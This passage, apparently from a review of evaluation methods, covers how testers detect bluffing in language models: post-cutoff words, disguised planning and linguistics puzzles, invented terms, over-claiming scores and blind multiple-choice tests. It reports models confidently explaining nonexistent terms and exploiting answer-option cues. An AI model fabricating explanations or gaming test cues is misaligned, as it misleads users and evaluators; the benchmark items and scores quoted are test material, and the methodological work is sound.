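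The invented words don't seem to be the main obstacle. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its earlier conclusion than when the fact undermined it. With thinking on, the gap was about one point on the same invented words.

Invented names such as "Zibbers" stop a model from recalling facts about the things named, but they don't stop it from guessing. Sadhu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they claim that correct answers can come only from reasoning about the information given, because the names mean nothing to a model. A model that never changes its answer will also be right whenever its earlier answer was correct and the new facts support it.

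### Words newer than the model

Testers can use real new words to examine what a model can do without a definition. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and phrases and dated each by the earliest use they could find with the right meaning. For words that lexicographers had also dated, the two dates were within a year of each other 90% of the time. With these dates, they could split the results for each of 21 models into words from before and after that model's training cutoff.

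Among other tasks, the models defined a word on its own, defined it after reading one sentence that used it, and chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. The gap question had four options: the right word, another new word formed in the same way, an expression rejected when the collection was compiled, and a near-synonym that didn't fit the sentence. Each cell in the table gives the score on words from before the cutoff, then from after it. A definition counted as correct only if a model judge considered it an exact match for the reference.

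| Model and cutoff | Defines the word alone | Defines it after one sentence | Chooses it for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, October 2023 | 22.1% / 7.1% | 45.2% / 31.6% | 90.5% / 84.4% |
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 51.2% / 21.2% | 70.9% / 49.4% | 97.1% / 92.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, January 2025 | 64.9% / 25.8% | 71.9% / 51.8% | 98.3% / 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, January 2026 | 40.8% / 11.2% | 62.2% / 41.8% | 92.8% / 86.4% |
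| GPT-5.6 Sol, February 2026 | 57.5% / 19.5% | 70.0% / 41.5% | 97.8% / 100% |
| Mean of 13 proprietary models | 34.7% / 11.1% | 51.7% / 31.2% | 91.1% / 83.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right word in all 22 questions about words that appeared after its cutoff. With so few questions, the newest models' scores on such words are rough.

Choosing a word was much easier than defining it. The 13 proprietary models chose the correct word 85.9% of the time when they couldn't define it and 96.0% of the time when they could. If the gap question is meant to test whether a model knows what a word means, then *u* is 0.960 and *g* is 0.859. A pass multiplies the odds that the model can define the word by only about 1.12, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.53.

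Some of the correct choices probably came from elimination. When the proprietary models chose wrongly, they picked the rejected expression only 8.9% of the time, so it was a weak distractor. But eliminating one option and guessing among the rest would give only 33%, far below 85.9%, so the models must also have used the sentence, the parts of the word, or partial knowledge of its meaning. A blind test with the sentence hidden would help separate these explanations.

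The 85.9% also includes words from before the models' cutoffs, which may have appeared in their training data. When asked to define a word, models were told to answer "don't know" instead of guessing, and such answers counted as failures. A model with a vague but useful idea of a word could therefore fail to define it and still choose it correctly. The result is good evidence that choosing a word correctly doesn't show the ability to define it, but weaker evidence that models can choose words they know nothing about.

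The training cutoff is not a sharp boundary between known and unknown words. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words that first appeared in its cutoff year. People write little about a word in its first months, so a model may have seen a word that new only a few times or not at all.

The parts of a new word can also reveal its meaning. *Gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence, keeps one syllable from each of three words, so it reveals little to somebody who has never met it, while "heat-wave pauper" reveals much more. The proprietary models could define 19.5% of the post-cutoff words that Kim and colleagues classed as highly transparent, but only 1.9% of the least transparent ones. An answerer who correctly defines a new word may therefore have worked out the meaning from its parts without knowing the word.

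Web search weakens the technique further, because a word from after the answerer's cutoff is held out only while the answerer can't look it up. On such words, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an exact definition 23% of the time without help and 70% with search. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 11% to 65%.

In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude words whose meanings are easy to guess. They collected English terms added to online dictionaries in 2022 and 2023, asked GPT-4 versions with earlier cutoffs to guess each term's meaning from its spelling, and favoured the terms whose guesses were furthest from the real definition. These included "Ziziphian", which means unable to see the good in others, and "tall relative", which means an influential patron. Models' accuracy fell by over 20% when they didn't understand the new term in a question.

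The date a dictionary added a word is a less reliable guide to the word's age than its first known use, because editors often add words years after people start using them. Deng and colleagues partly allowed for this by choosing new words and phrases with few earlier search results. They also had GPT-4 write the questions, which keeps annual updates cheap, but human checkers rejected about 19% of them.

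A sentence containing a new word may be difficult for other reasons. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) checked for this by replacing each new word with a common one that fitted the same sentence. In one example, "doomscrolling through the fall of civilization" became "smoking through the fall of civilization". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial systems correctly translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, and 67% to 73% after the replacement. The new words therefore caused much of the difficulty, but the systems still mistranslated roughly three in ten sentences without them.

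### Familiar puzzles in disguised vocabulary

Invented names can also disguise a familiar problem. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the solver works out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the names. In the version described in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". A model cannot rely on what it has read about stacking blocks unless it recognises the puzzle from its rules. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the aim is to see whether a model can recover the underlying structure without the usual words.

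At least one recent model solves nearly all the problems in the standard test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working on its own, solved an average of 97% of the problems in four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, and that its success rate varied little between sets. GPT-5-mini, also on its own, averaged only 76.6% and varied much more.

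Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 harder problems from eight kinds of puzzle. They gave models the problems both with ordinary names and with random strings in their place. The usual Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of theirs had hundreds. A program checked whether each plan worked.

| Model | Ordinary names, all puzzles (360) | Random names, all puzzles (360) | Ordinary names, Blocksworld (45) | Random names, Blocksworld (45) |
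|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised puzzles, including Blocksworld, from their rules, but never the other four. It could therefore have used remembered strategies on the four it recognised.

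However, recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's high score. When the names were random, it solved seven fewer problems in both groups, falling from 104 to 97 on the four puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the four it didn't. If it had depended heavily on recognising a puzzle, its score should have fallen much more on the second group.

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Korgul and colleagues (2025) disguised puzzles from linguistics competitions, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In a simple puzzle, the solver might be told that *tama* means "dog", *tamaki* means "dogs" and *suno* means "cat", and have to work out that "cats" is *sunoki*. A disguised version could use *pala*, *palavi* and *duro*, which makes the answer *durovi*. The solver still has to find the plural ending, but having read about the real language no longer helps.

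Choosing the new letters takes expertise because the rules of a language often depend on its sounds. If an ending changes after certain vowels, carelessly swapping the vowels can make the puzzle impossible. Experts designed the changes for the 1,203 questions in *LINGOLY-TOO*. Models did markedly better on the original puzzles than on the disguised ones. The difference tended to be larger for languages with more written material, which would be expected if models were using knowledge of those languages. But some models did better on the disguised versions of some problems, so a drop or gain on a single problem is weak evidence about whether a model used such knowledge.

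*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes individual examples from such puzzles and records which questions depended on them. A model that still answers correctly without a necessary example must have guessed or found the answer some other way. This kind of blind test doesn't change the spelling, so it avoids a problem that affects every disguised item.

Strange spellings may in themselves make a question harder. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and an unfamiliar string usually takes more of them than a common word. In WinoDict, neither the number of tokens in an invented word nor how closely it resembled English had a clear effect on accuracy. But each of those items had only one invented word, and it was pronounceable. A planning problem with random names may contain hundreds of meaningless strings, which a person would also struggle to keep track of. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer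 reasoning for these problems than for the ordinary versions.

A lower score on a disguised problem doesn't prove that a model solved the original from memory. The tester can check by asking an easy question in the same vocabulary, such as which object is directly on top of another. If the model gets that wrong, it may be losing track of the names. Wu and colleagues used a similar check for base nine. Short, pronounceable names should make them easier to track.

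## Questions about things that do not exist

An invented word can also catch a bluffer when the question doesn't define it. Suppose an examiner asks, "How does Pellworth steering help a car go round a bend?" A learner might reply that it angles the front wheels so that the tyres keep their grip. That sounds plausible, but Pellworth steering does not exist, so any explanation of how it works is wrong. A learner answers well by saying that they have never heard of it or doubt that it exists.

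Most ways of bluffing fail here. No practice paper contains the answer, and a learner who guesses from the words "steering" and "bend" will probably write the kind of reply that gets no marks. Accepting the question's premise, a harmless habit on an ordinary test, leads to a wrong answer. But a learner who rejects every unfamiliar name will get the question right without knowing anything about steering.

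A question can have a false premise without containing an invented word. Anyone who offers a reason in answer to "Why does a driver need a smaller gap on ice than on a dry road?" has accepted a false claim. This kind of question tests more knowledge than one about an invented name, because the learner has to know that drivers need a larger gap on ice.

### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists used invented names to test people decades before anyone tried this on language models. In 1972, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with consumer items that did not exist. They called the tendency to claim familiarity with them over-claiming.

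In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) used a questionnaire of 150 names in ten categories, such as fine arts and physical sciences. In each category, 12 names are real and 3 are foils, which sound plausible but refer to nothing. Respondents rate their familiarity with each name from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

The test includes real names because people who claim to know foils probably exaggerate their knowledge of real things too, and a score based only on foils ignores that. People who claim more real names also tend to claim more foils, so the number of foils alone doesn't separate over-claiming from knowledge. Paulhus and colleagues therefore calculated two scores. Accuracy measures how much more readily a person claims real names than foils, and bias measures how readily they claim names of either kind.

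In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated with IQ test scores at 0.48, and bias correlated with how knowledgeable the students thought they were at 0.40. Students who over-claimed in one category tended to do so in the others. In larger studies, the bias score remained valid when the researchers warned people about the foils or asked them to make a good impression. The result with warnings is useful for examiners, since candidates soon learn that a test contains made-up names.

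Over-claiming isn't always dishonest. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gives the example of "choraline", which some people claim to know because it sounds like chlorine. The researchers gave GPT an over-claiming questionnaire and stopped using it after the model scored perfectly twice. But such a questionnaire tests only whether a model claims to recognize a term, and a model that denies knowing a made-up term might still explain it when asked what it means.

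### Making and checking invented terms

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this difference with 62,411 invented terms and names, which a program assembled from real ones. To make a technical term, the program can join parts of two words and put the result into an existing phrase. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To name an event, a creative work or a place, the program attaches a less common word or phrase to a common pattern from the same category. For example, "Battle for" and "Wagner" become "Battle for Wagner".

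Some combinations turn out to exist. Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and rejected any that appeared even once. This removed 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates, or 28%, so a question writer who skipped the search would have included many real terms.

The search can't prove that the remaining terms don't exist, especially since Dolma's documents stop in 2023. In a sample of 2,260 terms and names, a language model with web search flagged 4.6% as real, and 6.9% had a similar form in Dolma. Leaving out either group changed each error rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

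A more serious problem is that a phrase nobody has used before can still have a clear meaning. One generated term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so an answerer could sensibly explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. Jung and Gonen treat any information about an invented concept as made up by definition. Their marking accepted a tentative guess based on the parts of a term but not a confident explanation. Question writers can avoid this problem by choosing terms whose parts don't combine into a sensible meaning.

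### Asking about existence and asking about meaning

Jung and Gonen tested 23 models on all or part of the collection, asking whether each thing existed, what it meant, and what date and place it was associated with. A model judge then decided whether each reply was an abstention. Admitting ignorance, suggesting a misspelling and asking for more context all counted. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

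On the whole test, six small open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for several other models on a sample of 1,060 technical terms. The table shows how often selected models treated those terms as real.

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
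| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS said that 4% of the terms existed, but it explained 55% of the terms when asked what they meant. It therefore explained at least half of the terms that it was asked about, even though it did not say that those terms existed. "What does this term mean?" implies that the term exists, while "Does this term exist?" prompts the answerer to consider that it might not. An examiner who wants to catch bluffing should therefore ask for the meaning first. Asking afterwards whether the term exists helps to show whether a wrong answer came from accepting the premise or from believing that the term was real.

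Larger and more specialised models were not reliably better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the smaller Llama in the table. SaulLM, a model trained for legal work, treated invented legal terms as real 90% of the time across the four kinds of question, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on. One medical model did better than its general counterpart and another did worse.

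More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose error rate on meanings fell from 55% to 41% at the medium setting. But about 20% of its replies at that setting never reached an answer, and Jung and Gonen left those out. If all of them were counted as errors, the rate would be about 53%, so the improvement may be very small.

A reply can also contain a bluff after an abstention, so a marker who stops at the first sentence will miss it. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there didn't seem to be any such event, then added a false story about a train derailment grounding a plane in Atlanta. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found such false claims in 11 of them.

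### Nonsense made from real terms

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains questions that use real professional vocabulary but make no sense. One refers to the "fiduciary intensity" of a company board's resolution. Lawyers use "fiduciary" to describe a duty to act in someone else's interest, but "fiduciary intensity" isn't a legal measure of anything.

The second version has 100 questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. They use 13 techniques for producing nonsense. petergpt, in *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's project page on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives examples such as "plausible nonexistent framework" and "misapplied mechanism". Three language models grade each reply, and the benchmark averages their grades:

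- Green means that the reply clearly rejects the premise.
- Amber means that it points out a problem but still works within the premise.
- Red means that it treats the nonsense as valid.

Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports the share of green replies for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The scores range from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% despite being one of the largest models with a published size.

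These scores depend heavily on how the benchmark treats amber replies. In results that petergpt added in May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 gave 34 green, 39 amber and 27 red replies. It noticed a problem in 73 questions but clearly rejected only 34. None of these results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve the scores, and for several model families it lowered them. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer instead of questioning the premise.

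### Does the benchmark reward bluntness?

The main objection to BullshitBench is that it partly measures style. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, analyses 8,000 of its graded replies. The marking instructions give no credit to a reply that treats a nonsensical term as a metaphor and then answers the question. A model that detects the nonsense but answers anyway to be helpful can therefore get the same grade as one that doesn't detect it.

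When asked about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash said that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it. All three judges graded the answer red. That grade is wrong if the question tests whether the model knows the term isn't established, but easier to defend if it tests whether the answer properly warns the user, because a lawyer could easily skip the opening remark and use the scoring system.

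Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 red replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. The true share may be higher, because the same search matched only a third of the green replies, all of which reject the premise. If it also caught only a third of such statements in the red replies, the true share would be about 18%.

The objection is right about individual replies, but regrading the 194 replies as amber would hardly change the comparison between companies. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, the average for Anthropic's models would rise from 1.352 to 1.364, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483. Even if the adjustments were three times as large, Anthropic would still be far ahead. This assumes that only replies that openly identify a problem deserve regrading.

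Ashita Orbis also argues that the apparent harm from reasoning is an artefact of the marking. In 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, scores rose in 8, fell in 11 and barely changed in 6. Reasoning tended to make Claude's replies shorter and other models' replies longer, and the marking instructions penalise a reply whose answer overshadows its objection. But the correlation between changes in length and score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation in the score changes.

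One of the critique's examples counts against its argument. Gemini 3 Pro flatly rejected the premise of a legal question when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and used psychological theories to answer it. Ashita Orbis sees deeper understanding in the second reply, but it looks more like the reasoning led the model to accept nonsense.

Examiners can avoid much of this dispute by giving separate marks for noticing the problem and for making it clear to the reader. The critique also recommends this, but argues that judging replies by their effect on the user is legitimate. A model that notices a made-up medical procedure but still gives instructions for it may do as much harm as one that doesn't notice.

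### Knowledge and readiness to claim it

Even with separate marks, a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score, because all 100 questions are nonsense. To detect this, the examiner has to include sensible questions and check that the model answers them.

Suppose a tester asks two models about equal numbers of real and invented terms. The first accepts 95% of the real terms and 40% of the invented ones, and the second accepts 60% and 5%. On invented terms alone, the second model looks much better because it gets 95% right and the first gets 60%. On real terms alone, the first looks better by the same amount, so both get 77.5% right overall.

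Paulhus and colleagues used signal detection theory for their questionnaire to separate the ability to distinguish real and invented terms from the willingness to accept terms as real. The theory assumes that each term feels familiar to some degree, and that the answerer accepts it if its familiarity is above a threshold. Real terms are more familiar on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, familiarity follows a bell curve with the same spread for real and invented terms. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d-prime (*d*′).

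Let *H* be the share of real terms that the model accepts (its hit rate) and *F* the share of invented terms that it accepts (its false-alarm rate). Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is 1.645. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

readiness to claim = ½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The second quantity is the standard measure of bias with its sign reversed, as in Paulhus and colleagues' study, so a higher value means the answerer claims knowledge more readily. *d*′ is 1.645 − (−0.253) = 1.90 for the first model and 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90 for the second.

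| Answerer | Accepts real terms | Accepts invented terms | *d*′ | Readiness to claim | Right on invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Second model | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 95% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | Very low | 100% |

The two models are equally good at telling real terms from invented ones and differ only in how readily they claim knowledge. With a high enough threshold for claiming knowledge, the first model would produce the same results as the second. Which is better depends on whether wrong claims do more harm than missed knowledge, and a scoring rule can penalise wrong answers accordingly.

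The formula doesn't work directly for the last row, because *z*(0) is infinitely negative. A common solution is to add half an acceptance to each count and one term to each total. With 100 terms of each kind, both rates become 0.5/101, so *d*′ is 0. An answerer who accepts everything also gets 0.

With only 100 real and 100 invented terms, the margin of error on each *d*′ here is about ±0.5, so a difference of a few tenths between two models means little. The assumption of equal spreads may also be wrong. The tester can check this by repeating the test after telling the models that many of the terms are invented. If the warning only makes them more cautious, their readiness to claim should fall while *d*′ stays about the same. If *d*′ changes too, either the assumption is wrong or the warning made the models examine the terms more carefully.

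### Why the real terms should be rare

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about real concepts. They counted a concept as common if it appeared at least 500 times in Dolma and as rare if it appeared 15 times or fewer. Many of the models abstained much more on invented concepts than on common ones, so they weren't rejecting everything. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Some of their apparent skill at spotting inventions may therefore be general caution.

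However, abstaining on a real concept is sometimes reasonable. Models often accepted that a common concept existed but replied that it had no particular date or place, and a scientific term may have neither. Real terms are therefore a fair control only if the questions about them have answers.

The models treated invented concepts much more like rare ones than like common ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the correlation between abstention on invented and rare concepts was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in research on how models handle unfamiliar material. The similarity is also a problem for examiners, because a model may reject an invented term only because it is unfamiliar, and would then reject many real terms for the same reason.

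A test that uses only common real terms can't show whether a model can tell rare terms from invented ones. Suppose a model accepts 99% of common terms, 10% of rare real terms and 5% of invented ones. Its *d*′ is 3.97 when the real terms are common but only 0.36 when they are rare, which means it can hardly tell rare terms from invented ones.

The rare terms should also resemble the invented ones in form, or the answerer can use the difference as a cue. Two people rated Jung and Gonen's invented names of events, works and places at 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.62 for rare real names. An answerer could therefore do better than chance by rejecting names that sound vague. The invented technical terms did not differ significantly from rare real ones. Models were somewhat more likely to accept invented terms that closely resembled real ones, so implausible inventions make a test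 easier.

Accepting a real term doesn't prove that the answerer knows what it means. *Vocabulary overclaiming* criticises questionnaires that count claims to know real items as knowledge, because people may exaggerate some of those claims too, and it adds an objective test of what people know. Jung and Gonen's comparison has the same limitation, since it recorded whether the models abstained on rare concepts but not whether their explanations were correct.

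The steering question needs a real counterpart, such as "How does Ackermann steering help a car go round a bend?" Ackermann steering turns the inner front wheel more sharply than the outer one because the inner wheel follows a tighter curve. A learner who rejects every unfamiliar name will fail this question. If the marker requires answers to mention the difference between the two wheels, a learner who says only that it angles the front wheels so that the tyres keep their grip will also fail.

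## Answer options and free-text answers

If the question about Ackermann steering were multiple choice, one of its options would have to mention the inner and outer wheels. A learner who had never heard of Ackermann steering might pick that option because it sounds the most like engineering. An examiner can measure how often this happens with a blind test, in which people see the options but not the question.

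### Running a blind test

A blind test has four steps:

1. Hide the stem and ask which option is most likely to be correct.
2. Shuffle the options.
3. Repeat with new orders. An answerer who picks the key in almost every order is responding to what it says, not to where it is.
4. Work out how much of the score could come from a habit of choosing certain positions.

The last step matters most when a tester saves money by showing each item only once, in its printed order. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, did this with a Ukrainian exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, got 29.2% right without the questions, when guessing among four options would average 25%. But it chose the first option 92% of the time, the third 7% and the fourth 1%, and these were correct in 29.0%, 24.1% and 22.3% of the items. Its habit alone would have earned

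0.92 × 0.290 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.29

so the content of the options added almost nothing.

A more direct method is to put the key in each of the four positions in turn. If a model picks each position with a fixed probability, regardless of the options' content, its accuracy with the key in a given position equals that probability. The four probabilities add up to 1, so the four accuracies must average 25%, however strongly the model favors some positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong position habit, picking the key 12.2% of the time when it came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its accuracy still averaged 35.7%, so it was using the content too. GPT-5.6 had almost no position habit and averaged 50.2%.

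*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a related check that pairs each question with another question's answer options. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance, so a higher score suggests that the options reveal the correct answer.

### The Ukrainian judges' exam

Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes its questions for candidates to the appeal courts, along with the answers. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 items with four options each. In one item, the question is what a person under 14 may legally do alone. The key is "perform minor everyday transactions" and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses "minor" here, not "various", so somebody who knows the code could reject that distractor without reading the question.

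In August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, took the blind test with eight random orders per item. It chose the correct answer 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 items right in all eight orders, whereas random guessing would be expected to do this for fewer than one item. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orders, which random guessing would achieve on 2.7% of items. This left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% blind.

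The exam was clean by that measure, but other models could still answer many of the remaining items. The table gives blind scores for all kept items in their printed order. The last two columns come from a sample of 400 kept and 200 removed items.

| Model | Blind, kept items | Expected from position habit | Blind, removed items | With the question, kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 95.8% |
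| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 42.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | 80.0% | 57.5% |

In further runs in November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% blind on the kept items and GPT-5.4 scored 34.9%. The other 14 models that had taken no part in the filtering scored at most about three percentage points above what their position habits alone would give. For GPT-5.6, with *u* = 0.958 and *g* = 0.515, a pass on a kept item multiplies the odds of understanding by only 1.86. It would multiply them by 3.83 if a blind answerer did no better than chance.

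The filter found real cues, since nearly every other model also did well on the removed items, but it could find only cues that Haiku could use. It also seems to have removed much of the law that models knew best. When Haiku could see the questions, it got 80.5% of the removed items right and 57.5% of the kept ones. Ovcharov advises filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller set of items, though this protects only against models no better than the filters at using cues.

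It is less clear what the strong models were using. Recognising quotations from statutes could explain a good part of their blind success. Ovcharov argues that it doesn't, because a program that searched Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option found the key in only 12.8% of items. That figure is misleadingly low because the program chose an option only when exactly one of the four appeared in the legislation. This happened in 19.6% of items, and the program was right in 65.1% of those. If it had guessed on all the others, it would have scored about 33%, not far below Haiku's 38.3%. A comparison found no clear sign that models did better when the key was a quotation, but it covered only 199 items.

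The models might also have memorised the exam, which has been online since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the items. They were no more likely to answer those items correctly in the blind test, although the margins of error were around 20 percentage points.

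### Rewriting the options

Many cues come from poor distractors, so an obvious fix is to write better ones. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 items with correct answers to other questions in the same area of law, so that every option was real law. Sonnet's score with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. With the question visible, it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

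The rewrite overcorrected because the replacement options resembled the question and therefore one another. The correct answer stood out, and Sonnet tended to pick one of the three similar options. Choosing replacements that resembled the correct answer reversed the cue but did not remove it.

Ovcharov considers a blind score of 16.8% as exploitable as one of 38.6%, because a bluffer could do the opposite of what the model does. But a bluffer who ruled out Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right (1 − 0.168)/3, or about 28%, of the time. A bluffer who knew that the correct answer was usually the odd one out might do better, but the study doesn't measure this.

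Distractors written by a language model bring other problems. MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the key from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. The extra options made random guessing harder but left plenty of cues. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with a correct distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the key is "zero" and one distractor is that the number does not change.

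Some exams avoid cues in the options by listing statements in the stem and offering combinations of them, such as "i and iii". Ovcharov ran the blind test on 1,655 items of this kind from LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%, although GPT-5.6 got 80.8% right when it could see the questions. An option like "i and iii" contains no legal content for a model to recognise.

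However, this format only moves the statements into the stem, where the blind test hides them along with the question. In a driving test, statement i might be "tyres grip a wet surface less well" and statement ii "rain makes the car heavier". A learner who sees the whole item can still choose the statement that sounds like a textbook. To test for that, the examiner should hide the question but leave the statements visible.

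### What a blind success means

Researchers disagree about whether an item is faulty if someone can answer it correctly without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues treat such an answer as a shortcut, because an answerer who hasn't seen the question can't be answering it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) reply that finding the right option can require the knowledge that the item tests.

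Researchers gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, without the questions. GPT-5 chose correctly 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then read 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

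This is good evidence that models can often reconstruct a question, but not that they reached the answer by doing so. A model that has picked the right option for a bad reason can still produce a question that fits it. In the driving example, a learner who chooses "tyres grip a wet surface less well" because it is the longest option will easily guess that the question was about wet roads.

BenchMarker, the auditing tool that Balepur and colleagues also used to search for items online, tries to distinguish reconstructing the question from using a shortcut. Suppose the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question. BenchMarker has three models choose an option without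 seeing the stem and then guess the question. If they choose correctly but the guess doesn't match the real stem, it flags the item as having a shortcut.

On TruthfulQA, models chose the correct answer without seeing the question on 83% of items, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. The model judge that compares the questions agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, but the annotators judged only whether the two questions matched. The tool would therefore also clear the driving item even if the models had picked its longest option, so the 6% is probably too low.

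Whether a real reconstruction counts as a bluff depends on what the item is meant to test. A candidate judge who recognises a genuine rule of law has shown some legal knowledge. But if the item is meant to test whether they can choose the rule that applies to a particular case, they have earned the credit without showing that they can do so.

Item writers can also learn what to repair by reading a model's reasoning. One ARC item asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine, the correct answer, with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

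A model that succeeds in a blind test may still use the question when it can see it. In 2024, Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 questions for *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, in pairs with identical options but different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which increases moisture. As with minimal pairs, a model that chooses the same option both times gets only one question right.

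They found that 12 models ranked in almost the same order on these pairs as on the original benchmark, so no model owed its high rank mainly to cues in the options. However, the order would also have stayed the same if all the models had relied on such cues to a similar degree. Giving credit only for complete pairs, as Elazar and colleagues did with Winograd schemas, would have tested directly whether they did.

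### "None of the others" as the key

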